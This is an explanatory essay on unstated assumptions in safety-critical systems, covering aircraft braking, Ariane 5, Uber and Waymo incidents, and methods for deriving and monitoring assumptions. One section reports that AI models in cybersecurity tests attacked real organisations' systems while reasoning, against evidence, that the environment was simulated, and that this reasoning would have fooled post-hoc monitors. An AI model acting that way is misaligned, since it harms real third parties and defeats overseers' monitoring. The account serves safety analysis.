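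An A320 has three means of slowing down after it lands. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous if they deploy fully in flight, so the aircraft's computers released them only when sensors indicated that it was on the ground:

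- The spoilers needed either compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or a wheel speed above 72 knots (37 m/s) on both legs.
- The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both legs.

The wheel brakes had a separate condition, based on wheel speed. These conditions all relied on the assumption that an aircraft will put its weight on both legs and spin up its wheels soon after landing.

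The Lufthansa crew landing in Warsaw had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as the airline's manual allowed. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first and the left wheels followed nine seconds later. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and the wind had turned. The flight recorder shows a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, when the limit was 10.

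| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Speed over the ground | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 87 m/s | The right shock absorber compresses |
| 4 | 1,110 m | 84 m/s | The crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 79 m/s | The left shock absorber compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 76 m/s | The spoilers are fully up |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 68 m/s | The reversers reach full power |
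| 31 | 2,800 m | 37 m/s | The aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 m | 30 m/s | It hits the embankment |

The pilot tried the wheel brakes as soon as the right wheels touched down, and when they didn't work he asked the other pilot to help. The brakes began to work about four seconds after the left shock absorber compressed. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

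The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, so the two loads of 6.3 tonnes were only about a fifth of its weight. But the wings were still producing lift, and both legs had to carry their loads at the same time. According to the Commission, this was possible only once the airspeed had dropped to 136 knots. The alternative condition for the spoilers, wheel speed, did not help either. There was little weight on the left wheels, and the aircraft was probably aquaplaning from the start. Tyres that aquaplane slide on a film of water, so the wheels may not spin up. A fast landing on a wet runway could therefore make both conditions fail, even though they look like backups for each other.

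The result "not on the ground" was correct by the computers' definition. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the software met its specification, but the aircraft did not meet the requirement that it can brake once it has landed. The Commission describes the sensor conditions exactly, but cites no document in which the designers stated the assumption that connected those conditions to a landing.

During the delay, the aircraft covered 755 m of runway and slowed only from 87 to 79 m/s. It then slowed at an average of 1.9 m/s² until the end of the runway. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped after about 1,990 m, with 40 m of runway to spare. This estimate is too rough, and the margin too small, to conclude that earlier braking would have prevented the accident, but it would certainly have made any impact much slower.

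The Commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions, including the decision to continue a fast, late landing when they could still have climbed away. It calculated that the excess speed over the ground lengthened the distance needed to stop by about 40 per cent. It listed the design of the braking systems and the lack of landing distances for the higher speed in the manual as further influences on the crew's actions.

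It recommended adding those distances to the manual and asked Airbus to study whether crews could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the sensors. An override would have helped in Warsaw, where the crew believed both legs were on the runway. However, it would also let a crew deploy the spoilers by mistake in the air, which the lock was there to prevent.

### A limit that held for the previous rocket

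The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of an assumption its designers had discussed. The breakup came 39 seconds after the ignition sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

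Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could restart a countdown quickly if it stopped at the last moment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

The software converted a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be greater than 32,767. Engineers had searched for conversions that might exceed such limits and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including this one, unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal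 velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

A runtime check detected the error. The specification required the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor so that a backup unit could take over. The Board attributes this rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, which are unlikely to affect two units at once. The backup ran the same software on the same flight, and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

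The project's partners had agreed at several contractual levels to leave the three variables unprotected. But the source code did not directly mention the reasons, and among the project's many documents the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so readers of the specification had no figure to compare with the limit, and the supplier had no reason to test the unit on the new trajectory.

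The Board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. Engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped this plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully tested. The Board recommended switching off the alignment software at lift-off and including trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also asked engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, and to give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code.

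### A pedestrian whom the software never classified as one

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car at about 20 m/s, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software recorded.

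The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
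|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

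The car's sensors therefore detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. The car was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate a car travelling at 20 m/s whose brakes take half a second to act stops in about 39 m. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed about 27 m to stop and only about 22 m remained.

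Even then, the car did not brake. To avoid harsh braking after false alarms, Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. The car hit the woman at 17 m/s.

According to the NTSB, Uber's software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their movement that they would cross if it classified them as pedestrians continuously. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The design therefore also assumed that classifications would stay stable long enough for the software to use an object's past movement. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, summarised the finding less specifically, saying that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers.

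Uber also assumed that the operator would watch the road. Its written procedures required operators to do so and to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Uber had installed a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was inactive while Uber's software was driving.

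The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limit allows even when a collision is unavoidable. It also restored the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention live, and left the factory-fitted braking available. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, an estimate the company made already knowing the details of the crash.

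### Cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car may occasionally request confirmation that its choice is safe, and with so many lights out at once, these requests formed a backlog. Some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

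Cars that ask remote assistance for confirmation will hold up traffic unless the answers arrive quickly. Waymo introduced this procedure early in its deployment and says it was effective in smaller power cuts, but a large power cut made many cars ask at once. The company doesn't say whether anyone had set a limit on the number of requests the procedure could handle, and it gives no figures for the requests or the delays. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, says some of the cars were also blocking one another. It suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance deals with each car separately.

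Waymo paused its service during the power cut. Afterwards it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it was adapting the confirmation procedure to its current scale.

### Isolation that nobody tested

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that an assumption it had written into its own test instructions was false. The tests, which an outside partner, Irregular, had built, used fictional targets to check whether Anthropic's Claude models could break into computer systems. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. Models then gained access to the systems of real organisations.

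Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, adds a fourth incident from January. The assumption had therefore been false in at least some tests for about six months.

Either company could have discovered this. Anthropic says it would have helped to test every route to the internet before a run, monitor the logs live, and review the records more thoroughly afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

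The models also received evidence that the internet was real. In July Anthropic said that they had falsely, but arguably reasonably, believed it was simulated. In September it withdrew that account and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this belief, despite considerable evidence against it. One model tested its surroundings at length and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised the mistake and stopped its attack.

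This kind of reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and found that these monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these tests.

Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. It also tells them to write the boundary as an instruction, "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails and the claim becomes false.

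### Where each assumption was

The previous classification of missed failures was based on the monitor, but these cases can also be sorted by how people had handled the assumption beforehand.

| Assumption | Was it written down? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft that has landed soon loads both legs or spins up its wheels | The Commission cites no statement of it | Apparently unstated |
| The rocket's horizontal velocity stays within the old range | The partners agreed on it, but the specification left out the new trajectory | Stated but lost |
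| Classifications stay stable enough to predict a path | The NTSB cites no statement of it | Apparently unstated |
| The operator watches the road | Yes, in Uber's procedures | Stated but rarely checked |
| Answers to confirmation requests arrive quickly | Waymo doesn't say | Unknown |
| The test environment has no internet access | Yes, in the instructions to the model | Stated but unchecked |

Fixing the unchecked assumptions required the least new knowledge. Anthropic and Irregular could have tested the connection, and Uber already had a camera pointing at the operator. For Ariane 5, someone had to find an old limit and compare it with a new trajectory. In Warsaw, someone would have had to imagine a landing in which an aircraft rolls along the runway for nine seconds without meeting the computers' definition of being on the ground.

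The types overlap because an assumption can be known to one group but not to another. The engineers who left the Ariane variable unprotected knew why they had done so, but for an outside reviewer the assumption was effectively unstated.

A false assumption can seem obvious after an accident because the investigation has separated it from the others that were true. The aircraft that crashed in Warsaw had made about 6,700 flights. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board notes that reviews in a programme of that size deal successfully with thousands of potential failures, and that errors like this one are not easy to detect. That difficulty is a weaker excuse where people had already identified the danger. The Ariane engineers had listed the variable that caused the failure among seven at risk, and the NTSB describes the risk from the limitations of Uber's software as anticipated.

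These cases also provide no failure rate, because they were included only when something went wrong. They leave out occasions when a similar assumption was true, or was false but did no harm. Waymo published the number of dark lights its cars crossed, but not how many cars got stuck. Anthropic's first review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had entered real systems. This counts harmful outcomes rather than isolation failures, and it was incomplete because the review had missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a seventh case.

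## Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

In most of these cases, people found the false assumption by working back from a failure. Engineers can look for such assumptions earlier by calculating them from a model, learning them from runs, or watching for signs of them while the system is in use.

### Working backwards from a requirement

A program can use a model of a system and a requirement to calculate what must be true of everything outside the model for the requirement to hold. The most useful answer is the weakest assumption, which excludes only situations that could lead to a violation. For the invented car, "the road is dry and the tyres are new" may be enough to ensure braking at 8 m/s². "The brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s²" is weaker, because it also allows a damp road with enough grip.

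In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated a weakest assumption for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

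Nobody can model everything that might affect the image, so the researchers left the camera and the network out of their model. They first confirmed that the controller meets the requirements if every estimate is correct. They then allowed the estimates to be wrong in any way, and a program worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that lead to them.

In the simplest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it points left, straight ahead or right. If it is on the right and pointing right, the estimate has to make the controller steer left. The estimate "in the centre, pointing right" is wrong but acceptable, because it also makes the controller steer left.

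The aircraft's true position is unknown during operation, so the researchers also derived an assumption about the estimates alone. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. If the first estimate makes the controller steer right, the next one must make it steer left, or the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor checks the estimates regardless of what caused them, so it needs no rules about fog or a dirty lens.

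This works because the aircraft in the model moves exactly as the controller commands, so the estimates determine its position. A crosswind could push a real aircraft off the taxiway while the estimates still satisfied the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues also note that an assumption is the weakest only for a particular set of signals. With fewer signals the program has to forbid more, and sometimes no assumption about the available signals is enough.

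The calculation took 82 seconds for a version with 303 possible estimates. But the monitor could be restrictive in practice. On a set of 11,108 images, when the aircraft was left of centre, one version of the network estimated that it was in the centre 68 per cent of the time. In a model based on such error rates, the chance of an alarm approached 100 per cent as runs grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

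### Assumptions that the sensors can check

The TaxiNet researchers knew which quantities described the aircraft's position. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, considers systems whose designers don't know all the objects and quantities that matter. Designers can't state an assumption about a quantity they haven't identified, so Seshia proposes deriving an assumption about the sensor readings and the system's own state and commands instead. As long as this assumption holds, the system must meet its requirement in every environment consistent with a model of the sensors. The assumption must be quick to check, and a violation should come early enough for the system to react.

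In Seshia's example, an autonomous car passes a line of slower cars at 20 m/s, and any of them might pull out. It needs 2 seconds and 40 m to stop. The lanes are 3 m wide and the cars 2 m wide, so a car in the middle of the adjacent lane is 1 m from the autonomous car's path. Seshia derives the condition that the nearest car must be moving sideways at less than 1 m/s and the second at less than 0.5 m/s. The second car's limit is lower because it has more time to cross the gap. Cars more than 40 m ahead don't matter, since the autonomous car can stop before it reaches them. A lidar can measure both sideways speeds, and the autonomous car repeats the check every few milliseconds.

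Seshia gives a typical stopping distance from this speed of 24 to 48 m, depending on the road surface, and uses 40 m for the example. On a surface that requires 48 m, a car 45 m ahead could also cause a collision. The derived condition on the neighbouring cars is precise, but it ignores this car because it assumes the road has enough grip to stop within 40 m.

Seshia worked this example out by hand and described an algorithm only for a simplified version of the problem. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, called the progress so far very preliminary and listed efficient algorithms and realistic sensor models among the things still missing.

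### How much deviation a design tolerates

Engineers can also start with the environment they expect and calculate how far it can change before the system becomes unsafe. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) describe the expected environment as a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A deviation adds steps that the designers did not expect. Their program finds the largest sets of extra steps under which the system still meets its requirement.

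The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, several of them fatal. Its X-ray beam was safe only with a part called the flattener in place. Ordinary model checking finds both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, safe under the assumption that a nurse selects a beam, presses "enter", waits for the machine to be ready and then fires.

The Therac-20 tolerates some operator deviations that the Therac-25 does not. Suppose a nurse selects the electron beam by mistake, presses the up arrow to go back, and changes to X-rays. The Therac-20 has a hardware lock that prevents it from firing until the flattener is in place. The manufacturer left this lock out of the Therac-25 because of its cost, so the newer machine could fire before the flattener was in place. The safety of the Therac-25 therefore depended on the assumption that nurses would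 never correct a selection this way. When the researchers changed the modelled software to ignore the keyboard until the flattener was in place, the modelled Therac-25 tolerated the same deviations as the Therac-20.

The model was built from a published description of the machine, after the cause of the overdoses was known. The example shows how the analysis works, but not that it would have found the error in time.

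The number of possible deviations grows quickly with the number of states and actions. Five states and 9 actions give 5 × 9 × 5 = 225 possible steps, and therefore 2²²⁵ sets of steps. A method from controller design avoids checking every set, although in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

The analysis can only rearrange states and actions that are already in the model. For a pump that gives patients pain medicine, it showed that unplugging the pump during treatment could make it unsafe. The analysis could find this because the model included plugging in and unplugging as actions. It could not have found a danger from loading the wrong drug, which the model left out.

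### Learning the conditions from simulated runs

Some models are too complex for a program to analyse in full, but engineers can still simulate them. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, learn assumptions from such simulations in four steps:

1. The program runs the model on randomly chosen inputs and labels each input good or bad, depending on whether the output met the requirement.
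2. It tries formulas in signal temporal logic, starting with the shortest, until one separates the good inputs from the bad ones accurately enough.
3. It searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the formula but leads to a bad output.
4. If it finds one, it adds it to the bad inputs and continues. If not, it outputs the formula.

One test of this method used a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The engine had to stay at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the car at or below 120 miles per hour. From 300 runs, the program learned that the throttle must stay below about 40.4 between times 240 and 480. This formula classified 98 per cent of another 300 runs correctly. The search for counterexamples can reject a formula that permits bad inputs, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

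The learned formula can contain only the model's inputs. The driver's inputs to this model are the throttle and the brake, so the program could not have learned that the road must not slope steeply downhill.

Another experiment used a model whose true assumption the researchers already knew. Its output became too large if a second input turned negative within 3 seconds of the first. The program learned a limit of 5 seconds instead. This error was on the safe side, but testing did not reveal it, because the resulting formula classified every training and test run correctly. The researchers suggest that the training data contained no runs with a delay of between 3 and 5 seconds.

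*Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen et al., 2019) presents a method for learning limits on what the environment does, such as how human drivers behave during a lane change. The limits cover the possible behaviour with high probability. If verification fails within these limits, the method uses the counterexamples to refine the limits.

### Shadows and skid marks

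Torfah and colleagues also worked with TaxiNet, but they trained a monitor to recognise the conditions in which the network could be trusted. They treated the network as a black box and simulated 500 runs, varying the weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there. For each moment in a run, they recorded whether the aircraft mostly met this requirement a few steps later. They then trained a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to predict that result from the conditions.

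The first monitor received only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms in clear weather between noon and 6 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow that confused the network. It raised far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. The monitor had no input for shadows, but time and cloud cover together predicted them. A learned monitor can therefore respond to a cause that nobody listed if that cause is related to one of its inputs.

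Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet from the runway's start. Black skid marks covered the centreline there, and they could not be predicted from the weather or the time. The researchers trained a second monitor with skid marks as an added input. After ten steps on a stretch of skid marks, this monitor switched to a controller that stood in for a human pilot and steered the aircraft back to the centre. Once the aircraft had passed the marks, the monitor switched back to TaxiNet.

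The researchers found the missing input by examining the failures that remained. They could do this because the simulator's runway had skid marks, without which these failures would not have occurred. On a real runway, the monitor would also need a reliable way to detect skid marks, preferably one that doesn't depend on the images that confuse the network.

*Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (Torfah) describes a framework that uses counterexamples to refine such monitors automatically, but it still learns from a given set of observations. *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) allows the specification to include variables that the monitor can't observe. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk, weighted over all the runs that could have produced its observations, exceeds a limit. Such a monitor could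 account for skid marks it can't detect, but only if the model includes them and gives their probability.

A program can also search for failures without a list of named conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces perception with a learned substitute that takes the system's state and hidden numerical inputs. The program samples both, and in the paper's experiments this found most of the failing runs. Someone still has to work out what a failure means in the real world, and the search cannot cover effects that the substitute never learned to reproduce.

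### Unfamiliar scenes and failing robots

A novelty detector can raise an alarm without a list of conditions, but *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar, and gets 20 of the unfamiliar images and 45 of the familiar ones wrong. A perfect novelty detector would raise 100 alarms, 80 of them for images the network classified correctly, and miss 45 of the 65 errors.

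An autonomous system can also misread a scene in which every object is familiar. For example, a car might stop for a stop sign printed on an advertisement. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a monitor in which a language model receives a list of the objects detected in a scene and reasons step by step about which of them could cause a mistake. In tests with a driving system and a robot that handled objects, the monitor recognised such anomalies effectively, and its explanations generally agreed with human reasoning. Engineers didn't have to list the anomalies, because the language model could draw on general knowledge. But the model can't reason about an object that the perception system missed, and a list of objects may not include how slippery the road is.

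Other detectors look for signs that a robot is about to fail at its task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs, so its training data contained no examples of the kinds of failure in its tests. It scores how unusual a run is and sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. With the best of several scores, its balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

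A score of 76 per cent could mean, for example, that the detector finds 80 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 28 per cent of successful runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, it would detect 40 failures and raise 266 false alarms. That many false alarms might be acceptable for a robot that can pause and ask for help, but not for a car that brakes sharply at every alarm.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to separate harmless novelty from failure. Its detector, FIPER, looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row and for high uncertainty about the robot's next actions. It needs no examples of failure, and it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. The tests covered only robots trained for a single task.

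*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements for robots that can attempt many tasks. The detector learns from the models' internal signals during successful and failed runs, and predicts failure on tasks absent from its training. It achieved the best balance between accuracy and speed among the methods compared, in simulation and with real robots. But a new task doesn't necessarily involve a new kind of failure, since a robot may drop a spoon for the same reason it dropped a cup.

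None of these alarms identifies the assumption that failed, so engineers still have to examine the run and work out the cause.

### Asking people and collecting evidence in use

In a hazard analysis, a team asks systematically what could go wrong. Often the team takes each quantity in the design and considers what would happen if it were higher, lower, late or missing. For the invented car, "less braking than expected" would lead the team to wet roads, oil and worn tyres, although the stopping formula contains none of them. Unlike the calculations above, people can bring in causes from outside the model. However, what they find depends on their experience, and engineers who have always worked in a warm climate may not think of ice.

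The question the team starts with also affects which assumptions it finds. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) cites ISO 26262, a standard with guidelines on hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. An analysis of malfunctions alone would miss the problem on the wet road, because the car's electronics work as designed there.

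UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and environment. The standard leaves designers free to choose their methods, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that it contains long lists of prompts about exceptional operating conditions. A team can use such lists to learn from what other teams have found.

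The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which test the safety case's claims against data from use. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. Suppose the invented car's safety case claims that emergency braking achieves 8 m/s² in at least 999 of 1,000 stops. If 30 of the first 1,000 stops fall short, the claim is in doubt even if no car has hit anything. Engineers can then look at those 30 stops and discover that it was raining, even though the indicator has no rule about rain.

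This is a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before serious harm occurs, whereas a count of collisions is a lagging indicator. Lagging indicators alone are not enough under UL 4600. Another leading indicator is how often a fallback activates unexpectedly, which can expose causes missing from the safety case. But an indicator can't test a claim that nobody made, and a cause that is rare and immediately fatal may give no earlier warning.

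Engineers can also compare the environment a system runs in with what they wrote down about it. *Analysis and Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems via Environmental Domain Knowledge & Modeling* proposes a separate model of what the designers know about the environment, with monitors that report situations outside that model. Engineers can then add those situations to the model. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) applies a similar comparison to perception. It builds a model of a vision system's errors from sample runs, proves a safety guarantee from that model, and then tests whether the guarantee also holds for data from the deployment environment.

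### The regress objection

A sceptic can object that each of these methods is still limited by choices people made beforehand, such as the signals, the actions in the model, the contents of the simulator or the claims in the safety case. A cause outside those choices can remain unstated however thorough the search is. No calculation can reveal a cause that leaves the observations unchanged, by the argument from indistinguishable environments.

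Every new monitor adds assumptions. TaxiNet needs a monitor for skid marks, and that monitor needs a detector that can recognise them. The detector may work only in good light, so it needs a light sensor, and the sensor works only if its cover is clean. Engineers could keep adding monitors indefinitely without reaching one that has no assumptions.

The objection is correct that no method can certify that a list contains every assumption about the real world, because the certificate would itself depend on a model of that world. But an incomplete list can still prevent failures, as it did when skid marks were added to the inputs of the TaxiNet monitor.

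The chain of monitors can also reasonably end with a light sensor, which engineers can test more thoroughly than a neural network because it is much simpler. If the sensor gives no usable reading, the aircraft can stop and wait for a pilot. This still assumes that stopping is safe, but that is easier to check than whether the network will interpret every image correctly. Designers can also make a condition less critical by adding a margin, as when the invented car drives slowly enough to stop with half its usual braking.

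A second monitor is most useful when it depends on different conditions from the first. If both fail in the dark, the second adds no protection there.

### How to tell whether a list is improving

A longer list of assumptions isn't necessarily better. Engineers could cover every failure by adding conditions that are almost always false, such as "there are no clouds", but the monitor would then raise an alarm in nearly every run.

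A fairer test is to fix both the old and new lists of conditions, then collect failures that were not used to write either. Suppose 50 failures occur. Before 30 of them, the system had violated a condition on the old list. Before 10 of the other 20, it had violated a new condition. If 20 per cent of safe runs also violate a new condition, engineers would expect about 4 of those 20 failures to follow such a violation by chance. Ten or more would do so by chance in fewer than 1 per cent of such tests, so the new conditions are probably linked to failure. However, a monitor that checks them would also raise false alarms in a fifth of safe runs.

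Engineers can also test a search method by hiding an assumption they know and checking whether the method recovers it. The experiment with the 3-second limit did this and revealed an error that hadn't shown up in ordinary test data. For a robot, one team could add an undisclosed hazard to a simulator and another could search for it. The first team can only add hazards it can imagine, so the test doesn't measure how well the method finds hazards that nobody has thought of.

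The failures themselves give some indication of how much is missing. I. J. Good published a formula in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often new observations will belong to a category that has not appeared before. Applied to failures, the estimate is

number of causes seen exactly once / total number of failures

If engineers have investigated 100 failures and 12 causes have each appeared only once, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 12 per cent. If that chance falls to 2 per cent over the next few hundred failures, the list of known causes is becoming more complete for the system's operating conditions.

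This estimate itself relies on the assumption that future failures will have the same mix of causes as past ones, so it may be far too low when a fleet moves to a new city or winter begins. It also needs many failures, because after a single accident it always gives 100 per cent. For systems where even one failure is unacceptable, engineers therefore have to apply it to near misses or simulated failures, and the result is useful only to the extent that those events are representative of real accidents.
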